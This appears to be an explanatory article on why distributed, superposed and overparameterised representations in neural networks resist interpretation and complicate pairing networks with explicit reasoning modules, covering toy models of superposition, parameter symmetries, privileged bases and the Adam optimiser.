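# Overparameterised and entangled representations in deep networks: why they are hard to interpret and hard to combine with deliberation modules

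## What are distributed, entangled and overparameterised representations?

Deep neural networks are computer models that learn a task by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights to fit examples. As they learn, they form internal representations, which are patterns of activity that encode something about the input, such as the colour of an object in a picture or the subject of a sentence. These patterns arise from training rather than design. Typically, each concept involves many parts of the network, and each part helps represent many concepts. This makes networks hard to interpret and complicates a long-standing plan in artificial intelligence to pair a learned network with a second component that reasons in explicit steps. Researchers describe the difficulty using terms such as "distributed", "entangled" and "overparameterised", which refer to different conditions.

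### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of other neurons by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to produce a number called its activation. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input.

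The activations of a four-neuron layer form a list of four numbers, or a point in a four-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron. Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that if information is spread across neurons, the natural object of study is the whole space. A concept may then correspond to a direction that runs diagonally between the axes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "feature" for a geometric structure in this space that both predicts the presence of a concept and affects what the model does. The second condition matters because a layer can contain information that the rest of the network does not use.

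Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. If *h* is the stream before a given layer, and one leaves out a normalisation step, the layer computes

*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

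*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Here the attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary block of neurons, transforms the information at each position. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream is a channel they all share. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer adds its negative.

Many neurons share the stream's limited dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. Components can keep their outputs separate by using different subspaces, which are lower-dimensional slices of the stream. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, found that early layers wrote features into small subspaces that later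 layers read. The stream's axes have no special status, because rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Local and distributed coding

In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) recommend this in *Distributed Representations* as an alternative to a local representation, which gives each concept its own unit and is the most direct way to store concepts in a network.

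They argue that distributed representations generalise automatically between similar things. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it stores the fact by changing the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. This also changes the effects of similar patterns, including the one for gorillas, so the network now predicts that gorillas like onions too. In a local code, the gorilla unit has its own connections, so nothing carries over unless the designer adds another mechanism. When the facts are unrelated, this spillover is harmful and is called interference. Orthogonal patterns (patterns at right angles to one another) would prevent interference, but they would also prevent the automatic generalisation.

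The other part of the case concerns efficiency. Take a group of units that must encode the position of a dot in a plane. A local scheme cuts the plane into small cells with one unit each, so that 100 units distinguish only ten positions along each side. Hinton and colleagues instead gave each unit a large circular zone that overlaps with many others. As the dot moves along a line, the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and with larger zones there are more edges to cross. For *n* zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the accuracy *a* follows

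*a* ∝ *n r*^(*k*−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the encoding 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone becomes less precise. The scheme fails when many dots are close together, and it helps only where neighbouring positions call for similar responses.

Local codes still have one advantage for interpretability, because a dedicated unit acts as what the chapter calls a "handle". It is easy to name, and the person who built the network can tell what it stands for. Hinton and colleagues warned, however, that this sense of understanding can be illusory if the network's behaviour depends on a whole pattern of interacting influences.

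Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, let a network find its own patterns, whereas in most demonstrations of that time the experimenter chose them. The task was to complete facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with identical structure. The input gave each of the 24 people a separate unit, so it carried no information about who resembled whom, and the network had to compress it into six units before combining a person with a relationship such as "aunt". After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of the six units mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and another the branch of the family. The training facts named none of these properties. In two runs from different random starting weights, the network got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in the other. Four test facts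 are too few to show much about how well such networks generalise. The result does show that training can produce a distributed code whose individual units a person can still interpret, although Hinton had added a procedure that shrinks unneeded weights to make the network's weights easier to interpret.

### What "entangled" can mean

People often use "entangled" to describe any of several properties of a network. A layer of four neurons that receives coloured shapes is enough to show how these properties differ.

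If four neurons stand for red, green, circle and square, a green square activates two of them. Whether this code is distributed depends on the concept, because "green square" is spread over two neurons that also serve other objects, while "green" has its own neuron. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls this kind of distribution composition. It uses examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe to argue that composition and superposition are competing strategies, so "more distributed" is a misleading scale. With four colours and four shapes, a code with one neuron per combination needs 16 neurons, and a compositional code needs eight. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. But a weighted sum of neurons cannot pick out most single colours and shapes from the dense code, and the code cannot represent two objects at once in any general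 way.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which can happen even without crowding. Rotating the axes of the "green" and "square" neurons by 45 degrees turns green into (0.7, 0.7) and square into (−0.7, 0.7). Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers the original representation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a similar rotation to argue that polysemanticity depends on the choice of coordinates. Some apparent polysemanticity may only reflect shared word forms. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a financial bank may be responding to the word "bank" before the model has distinguished the two meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that word form explained most of the overlap it examined, leaving a small remainder for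 genuine superposition.

In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. In the smallest case, one number carries two features, with +1 for "striped" and −1 for "dotted". An object that is both gets a zero and looks plain, so the code works as long as such objects are rare. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats superposition as a subtype of distributed representation, which fits Olah's division. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) returns to the 1986 argument about generalisation and suggests that related concepts may overlap because they are related, so overlap alone does not prove that a layer ran out of dimensions.

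Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, introduced the term "fracture" for cases where a network splits information about one concept into redundant pieces and uses them separately in different contexts. Suppose that the four neurons stand for red circle, red square, green circle and green square. Each neuron has one clear meaning and nothing overlaps, but "green" is split between two disconnected neurons, so whatever the network learns about green circles it must learn again for green squares. An outside observer could still predict greenness perfectly by adding the two activations. The paper reserves "entangled" for functions that ought to be independent but influence each other, as in an image generator where the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. The opposite of both is a unified,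 factored representation, which has one mechanism per capability and keeps separate capabilities apart. How much fracture ordinary training produces is an empirical question.

Finally, a representation may not be identifiable, meaning that the available data and assumptions do not determine it uniquely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example using word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix *M* and apply the inverse *M*⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the outputs stay the same for every input, but each coordinate of the embedding now means something else. Layers with an activation function such as ReLU allow fewer such changes, because the function acts on each neuron separately and so gives the neuron axes a special role. Shi and colleagues point out that even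 decoding the value of every feature accurately does not establish that the directions found are those that generated the data.

### Overparameterisation

A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data, so that many settings of the weights fit equally well. Imagine a network that must output 1 for green squares and 0 for red circles, and that meets no other objects in training. Let its output be

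*a* · green + *b* · square

Any *a* and *b* that sum to 1 fit the training data. The network can rely on colour (1, 0), on shape (0, 1), or on both equally (½, ½). A single weight would have been enough, and the training data give no basis for choosing among these settings. But the three settings give different outputs for a green circle (1, 0 and ½), so the surplus weight leaves the network's behaviour on new inputs undetermined. The matrix *M* in the previous example doesn't cause this problem, because it changes the network's internals without changing its behaviour.

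When several settings of the weights fit the data, which one training produces may depend on something that has little to do with meaning. Hinton's weight-shrinking procedure, for example, in effect penalises the sum of squared weights. It would favour two weights of ½ over weights of 1 and 0, since ¼ + ¼ is less than 1. Hinton noticed that the procedure sometimes led two units to develop nearly the same weights at half the size, so that they shared a job one unit could have done.

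A network can have too many weights and too few dimensions at once. For example, two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them, which may be far more than the training data require, but each layer has only 1,000 dimensions for representing all the features that are useful for the task.

### What a deliberation module needs

A deliberation module is a component that reasons in explicit, successive steps, such as a planner, a logic program, a theorem prover, or a second network reserved for slow reasoning. Writers on the subject often borrow the psychological terms "System 1", for fast, automatic judgement, and "System 2", for slow, effortful reasoning, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made popular. They compare the learned network to System 1 and the module to System 2. The metaphor describes a division of labour in human thinking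 but does not explain how a network's activations could serve as the premises of an argument.

For that, the module needs variables it can read. For example, a program with the rule "pick up anything that is green and square" needs a value for "green" and a value for "square", and it needs to know which object each value belongs to. The four-neuron compositional code fails when there are two objects. A red circle next to a green square activates all four neurons, and so does a red square next to a green circle. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Using one unit per combination solves it, but requires many more units and causes the fracture described above. By comparison, a polysemantic layer that is only rotated is a minor obstacle if someone knows the rotation.

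Each variable also needs a stable meaning. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, and they assume that deep networks encode both the symbol and the concept as distributed patterns of activity. A logic program handles only the mark. If the pattern behind "green" means one thing for circles and another for squares, or shifts as the network continues to train, the program will still draw formally valid conclusions, but from false premises. Hinton encountered a version of this problem in the 1986 family-tree paper, whose scheme gives "John" one pattern as the person who hits Mary and a very different one in "Mary divorced John". Hinton proposed giving each concept a single canonical pattern, with a mechanism to translate between it and the patterns for particular roles. Ordinary training does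 not guarantee that a network will have such a mechanism.

Lastly, the module needs a way to write its results back. In a transformer, anything can add a vector to the residual stream, but the addition works only if later layers read from that subspace and interpret the vector as intended. In an entangled network, a correction to the colour may also alter the shape. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms. A module that wrote its result along this one direction could work on every request its designers tried and still leave another route to the same behaviour untouched.

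## Why does a network's behaviour not determine its internal representation?

Anyone who connects a deliberation module to a trained network must find out which activations represent what. The network's outputs are not enough to determine this, because networks with very different activations can compute the same function. This is easiest to see in a network with no activation function.

### A linear example

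Take a network that applies two weight matrices in turn:

*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The matrix *W*₁ turns the input *x* into hidden activations, and the readout matrix *W*₂ turns those into the output. The trick that worked for word embeddings works here too. For any invertible matrix *G*, replace *W*₁ with *GW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*G*⁻¹, and the changes cancel:

(*W*₂*G*⁻¹)(*GW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

Suppose that *W*₁ is the identity matrix, so that the two hidden units simply copy the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that *W*₂ = [1, 2]. The output is *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. If *G* = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the hidden units become 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the readout becomes [−1, 3]. The output is

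−(2*x*₁ + *x*₂) + 3(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂

as before. In this mixing network, both units respond to both inputs. The first unit has a negative readout weight, so a researcher who looked at it alone might conclude that it detects evidence against a high output, although the output rises with both inputs.

A compressed network can compute the same function by storing only the weighted sum. No choice of *G* turns the copying network into this one, because an invertible matrix preserves the number of independent directions in the hidden layer.

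| | Copying network | Mixing network | Compressed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | *x*₁ and *x*₂ | 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.67(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) and 0 |
| Readout weights | 1 and 2 | −1 and 3 | 1.50 and 0 |
| Cosine similarity between the hidden vectors for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 7 | 17 | 4.5 |

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce unrelated activations in the copying network but almost identical ones in the mixing network. The similarity between activations therefore depends on the particular weights as well as on the task.

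Weight changes that preserve a network's function are called parameter symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists them for each common type of layer. The linear example applies almost unchanged to standard attention. An attention head compares tokens through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two does not change that product.

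### What narrows the choice

A nonlinear activation function removes most of this freedom. If a ReLU follows the hidden layer, the copying network outputs 1 for the input (1, −1) and the mixing network outputs −1, so *G* no longer preserves the function. Reordering the neurons still preserves it, as does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Networks that use tanh instead allow reordering and sign flips, and Zhao and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, these are the only symmetries such networks have. ReLU networks can have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum never rises above zero always outputs zero, whatever its exact weights.

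Surplus neurons restore some of the lost freedom. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) describes how to copy a neuron and split its outgoing weights between the copies, either equally or 90% to 10%. One can also add neurons whose outgoing weights cancel. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe et al., 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries can change the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features.

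These three operations are enough to make comparisons between networks unreliable. Researchers often compare a network with a reference, such as brain recordings, by correlating the similarities between inputs in each. Theiss and colleagues showed that for ReLU networks, the range of possible correlations widens with the number of neurons up to a limit that does not depend on the function the network computes. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, the range at this limit typically runs from almost −1 to almost +1 for any reference. With ten test inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to reach the limit.

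Weight decay, the kind of weight-shrinking procedure Hinton used, favours some of these equivalent networks over others. In the table it favours the compressed network, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. In a ReLU layer, it favours a balance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which removes the freedom to rescale them. Weight decay does not remove duplicate neurons, because two copies of a neuron with every weight divided by √2 have the same total penalty as the original. Theiss and colleagues found conditions under which the smallest total weight uniquely fixes the similarities between inputs, however wide the network is, although the individual neurons can still differ.

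How a network is trained also affects its internal representation. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step changes both weights equally, so it lies along (1, 1) rather than (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step lies along the gradient. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent.

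Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, used nine training algorithms to try to recover a simple 40-by-40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it, so infinitely many matrices fitted perfectly. Gradient descent and three other algorithms that ignore the choice of axes each achieved a relative error below 0.3 at their best settings. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at all five learning rates at which it fitted the measurements. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key matrices. The two copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

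### Privileged bases

A layer has a privileged basis if something makes its neuron axes different from other directions in activation space. In a ReLU layer, the activation function does this, so it is reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, although the neuron may still be polysemantic. A transformer's residual stream should have no privileged basis, because the matrices around it can absorb a rotation. *ARO* (2026) notes that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix. If some part is fixed and cannot absorb the rotation, as with the frozen output matrix in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the residual stream can no longer be rotated freely.

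In practice the stream does have special axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 dimensions. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over many coordinates, and the coordinates would follow a bell curve. The researchers tested for this with kurtosis, which equals 3 for a bell curve and rises as extreme values become more common. It was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random.

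They then looked for the cause. The special axes remained when they made the normalisation step independent of the axes. Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its error, so the finished model did not depend on the axes. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the ordinary model, which suggests that the special axes are an unnecessary side effect of training. By elimination, they suspected the Adam optimiser.

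Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with a form of gradient descent. Under Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value, while under gradient descent it stayed at about that value. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, which helps explain why nobody abandons Adam to avoid the problem. The comparison covers only one small model, but it isolates the cause well. The result also means an axis in the residual stream can stand out for reasons unrelated to any concept.

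### When does the task shape the representation?

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for every two-layer linear network that reaches the lowest possible training error. They made no assumptions about the structure of the data or the training algorithm. They described each network by its similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs.

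The formulas describe four types of solution. General solutions only have to fit the training data. Least-squares solutions must also have the smallest possible overall map from input to output, so input directions that never occurred in training don't affect their output. Both types allow almost any hidden representation, so Braun and colleagues call them task-agnostic. They illustrated this by choosing weights that made the hidden activations for items in a semantic hierarchy form the outline of an elephant while the outputs remained correct.

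The other two types minimise either the total size of the weights or the combined size of the hidden activations and the readout weights. In both, the training data alone determine the similarity matrix, so Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. Items close in the hierarchy then have similar activations. But the hidden layer can still rotate freely without changing any dot product, so a task-specific representation need not have interpretable neurons.

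Networks in practice often do have representations that reflect their task, and Braun and colleagues asked what could produce them. Good generalisation cannot do it in this setting. The error on new data depends only on the outputs, and therefore on the product *W*₂*W*₁, which is the same for all three networks in the table. Robustness to input noise fails for the same reason. Random noise of variance σ² on each input adds an expected error of

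(σ²/2) ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In the example it equals 5 for every network, so noisy inputs give no reason to prefer one hidden layer to another.

Noise in the weights is different because it acts inside the network, before the two matrices can cancel. An error in a readout weight reaches the output multiplied by a hidden activation, and an error in an incoming weight reaches it multiplied by a readout weight. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error over *P* training inputs, collected in a matrix *X*, is

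(1/2*P*) (‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² + *c*)

where *c* does not depend on which solution the network uses. If the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first two terms add up to the sums of squared weights in the table, 17 for the mixing network and 4.5 for the compressed one. Any activation that the task does not need adds to the first term and brings no benefit. Reducing all the activations is no solution either, because the readout weights must grow to compensate. The minimum therefore discards irrelevant information and balances the two terms, which leaves only rotations free.

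ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits showed similar behaviour. Their activations for 1,024 images could be rearranged into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Adding rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons to trained networks also left their function exactly the same. Weight noise damaged these expanded networks faster than the originals, although the damage was smaller with duplicated neurons because their errors partly averaged out.

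The analysis shows what robustness to weight noise would produce, but not that ordinary training always optimises for it. Separately trained networks often arrive at similar representations, and one proposed explanation is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that if networks grow along with their tasks, the number of possible implementations need not shrink. They argue that something beyond the task must explain the similarity, such as a bias towards small weights.

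Braun and colleagues also let a network's weights drift among equivalent solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon became inaccurate, although the network's outputs had not changed. A deliberation module that reads a hidden layer could fail in the same way after further training, and testing the network's own outputs would not reveal the failure.

### Same observations, different interventions

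An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes determine it. For the input (1, 1), the copying and mixing networks both output 3. If we set the first hidden unit to zero, the copying network outputs 2 and the mixing network outputs 6. We could not have predicted this difference from their inputs and outputs, however many we recorded.

Part of the disagreement arises only because the networks encode the same inputs differently. Someone who knows *G* can remove the contribution of *x*₁ from the mixing network by subtracting *x*₁ times (2, 1) from its hidden activations, and the output becomes 2*x*₂, as in the copying network. The compressed network's hidden layer cannot be translated into the copying network's, because it holds only the sum *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. A module with access only to this layer cannot recover how much each input contributed, so it cannot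 remove one contribution and keep the other.

Networks can also give the same outputs on every input anyone has observed but different outputs on others, as in the earlier example of the green square and the green circle. The ReLU versions of the copying and mixing networks give the same output when neither input is negative, as with the brightness values of an image, but they differ at (1, −1). Zhao and colleagues call a change of weights that preserves the outputs only on particular data a data-dependent symmetry. Interventions often expose such differences because they create combinations that the usual causes never produce.

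*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues that different internal mechanisms can agree even on the results of every intervention on observable variables, so an error in a mechanism may be undetectable from outside. Thomas attributes fractured and entangled representations to this lack of a unique mechanism, and proposes models built from explicit constraints that a person could edit one at a time. The proposal is purely mathematical so far. In a concrete case from Kumar and colleagues, networks from the Picbreeder website and conventionally trained networks draw the same images but respond differently to changes in their weights.

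Whenever a deliberation module writes a result into a hidden layer, it intervenes in the network's computation. Networks with the same normal performance can respond to this intervention in many different ways, so the module's designers have to test its effects directly.

### Why surplus parameters help anyway

In experiments, a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to 1989. It is more complicated than what textbooks used to teach, which was that a model with too many parameters would fit the noise in its training data and predict badly.

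The later explanation relies on the same freedom that leaves representations undetermined. At the threshold, the model has barely enough parameters to fit the data, so fitting every noisy example distorts the function it learns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the peak as an explosion of variance, meaning that the fitted function changes greatly from one training sample to the next. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and training can settle on a smoother fit. Wilson argues that adding parameters increases the share of the space occupied by simple solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, which makes them easier to find. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can derive the curve rigorously for linear regression and some related models, but there is still no complete theory for deep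 networks.

The surplus neurons that make a network hard to read also make it easier to train. Sareen and colleagues proved that duplicating neurons can create equivalent solutions around which the error surface is more evenly curved, so gradient descent progresses faster. They also showed that, once a network is wide enough, widening it further raises the chance that training starts near a solution.

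Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that suitable regularisation, such as weight decay, removes the peak, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find one. Wilson adds that many large language models are not overparameterised relative to their data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that such models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a billion parameters, which is far less than the text they usually train on. More data can rule out some of the functions a model might otherwise learn, but it cannot distinguish between pairs of query and key matrices that have the same product.

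## Why do networks store more concepts than they have neurons?

Surplus weights let a network arrange its internal representations in many ways, but they do not give its layers extra dimensions. In the earlier example of two 1,000-neuron layers joined by a million weights, the weights store what the network has learned across all inputs, but each layer has only 1,000 numbers to represent the current input. If 50,000 concepts would be useful, the network has 20 weights per concept, but a layer has too few dimensions to give each concept its own axis. The network must either ignore most of the concepts or let them share dimensions. Sharing causes little interference when concepts are rare, because almost all of the 50,000 are absent from any one input.

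### The toy model

This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody has a list of the concepts it uses. In their 2022 work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on features they had chosen themselves. The input *x* is a list of *n* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list into *d* hidden dimensions, where *d* is smaller than *n*, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

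*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction that represents feature *i*, and *b* is a list of learned constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error, summed over inputs and features and weighted by each feature's importance *I*ᵢ:

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The importance stands for how much a feature would help with a real task.

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features in a dimension each and dropped the others, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, and the less important ones began to share dimensions first. In another experiment, with five features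 and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when the features were dense, four as two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%.

The loss explains why the ReLU matters. For the linear network, it behaves like

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*W*ᵢ‖²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents another feature. The second is the interference, which rises when directions overlap, and in a linear network it always cancels the gain from squeezing in an extra feature. With a ReLU, some interference is free. If only one feature is active, a direction that overlaps negatively with it gives a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. A negative constant in *b* can remove small positive readings in the same way, although it also weakens the reading of the active feature.

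### When sharing pays

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows how sparsity and importance work together. Suppose that each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability *p*, independently of the other. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1, as in the earlier code for striped and dotted objects. It reads them with ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*), which fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network misses both. The expected cost of sharing is therefore (*I*₁ + *I*₂)*p*². If the network instead reserves the dimension for the first feature and always outputs zero for the second, the cost is *I*₂*p*. Sharing is better when

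*p* < *I*₂ / (*I*₁ + *I*₂)

Shi and colleagues work through the case of two equally important features, where each must be on less than half the time for storing both to be worthwhile. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, each must be on less than one-eleventh of the time, because otherwise the damage to the important feature outweighs the benefit of storing the minor one.

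Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance for their version of this problem. The networks either left out the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved a simplified version exactly and found that when both features are common and important, they can also point the same way, so the network stores roughly their sum.

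Correlations between features also affect how they are arranged. In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while features that always occurred together tended to be at right angles. Without enough room for right angles, correlated features moved side by side or merged. The exact conditions for sharing also depend on the model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a quadratic model in which, according to Shi and colleagues, sharing is optimal only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a bell curve. Sparsity helps in this model because a feature that is usually zero can have a very high kurtosis.

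The two-feature code also shows that the choice of readout affects how much can be recovered from a layer. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 99% when each feature is on 1% of the time. A deliberation module with a linear readout could therefore miss a concept that the network's next layer can recover almost perfectly.

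### Three features in two dimensions

Place three features in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, so that any two of their directions have a dot product of −½:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−½, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−½, −0.87)

To read the features, take the dot product of the hidden vector with each direction and apply a ReLU.

| Active features | Hidden vector | Three dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
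| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (½, 0.87) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A single active feature is recovered exactly because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. With two active features, the ReLU removes the −1 but leaves both active features at ½ instead of their true value of 1. If a deliberation module counted a concept as present above 0.75, it would detect "green" or "square" alone but neither in a green square. A threshold of 0.25 would fix this for features that are either on or off. If features vary in strength, however, a strong one can reduce a weak one's output to zero. With the first feature at 1 and the second at 0.4, the dot product for the second is 0.4 − ½, which the ReLU sets to zero.

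The hidden vector still contains the information about the second feature, though. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store amounts of red, green and blue. If at most two of the colours are present, a more elaborate decoder could work out their amounts from the hidden vector. No decoder can always do this when all three may be present, because a dark red with amounts (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, ⅔, ⅔) have the same hidden vector.

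### Packing many features

Interference between pairs is much weaker in high dimensions. Suppose that *n* directions of length 1 share *d* dimensions, with *n* greater than *d*. A classical result, the Welch bound, states that the largest overlap between two of them (the absolute value of their dot product) is at least

√((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

For the triangle this is ½. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.03, and adding more features barely raises it. The bound is a minimum, but for any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

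Counting directions overstates what a layer can use, because interference from several active features adds up. If ten features are active and each overlaps with an inactive one by 0.03, the inactive feature can read as high as 0.3. With a hundred active features it could reach 3, although positive and negative overlaps would usually cancel to leave about 0.3. The number of features active at once is therefore a tighter limit than the number stored. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to *k*² if it must work for every combination of *k* active features. A decoder that searches for the few active features that best explain the hidden vector needs only about *k* log(*n*/*k*) dimensions, but an ordinary layer does not do this search.

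The exponential figure also assumes that *k* stays fixed as *n* grows. In the toy model, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so the number of active features grows with the total. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of recoverable features can then grow only linearly with the number of dimensions, although the number of features per dimension rises steeply with sparsity.

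Small overlaps between features also make a network easier to attack. An adversary can change many features slightly, and together these changes can greatly alter the value read for another feature. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

### What the proofs of 2026 cover

The 2022 results came mostly from experiments. In 2026, mathematicians proved several of them for simplified versions of the model.

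Ivanitskiy and colleagues count a readout as correct if it is positive for exactly the active features, and they assume that every feature is 0 or 1, so no active feature is too faint to detect. If features switch on independently at random and their directions are well spread, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about *d*/log *n* active features. If it must succeed for every combination, randomly chosen directions allow only about √(*d*/log *n*). For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the formulas give 87 and 9, ignoring constant factors. Directions arranged to overlap equally, where such arrangements exist, raise the second limit to about √*d*. A module that reads a superposed layer could therefore be reliable on typical inputs but fail on some combinations of a dozen concepts.

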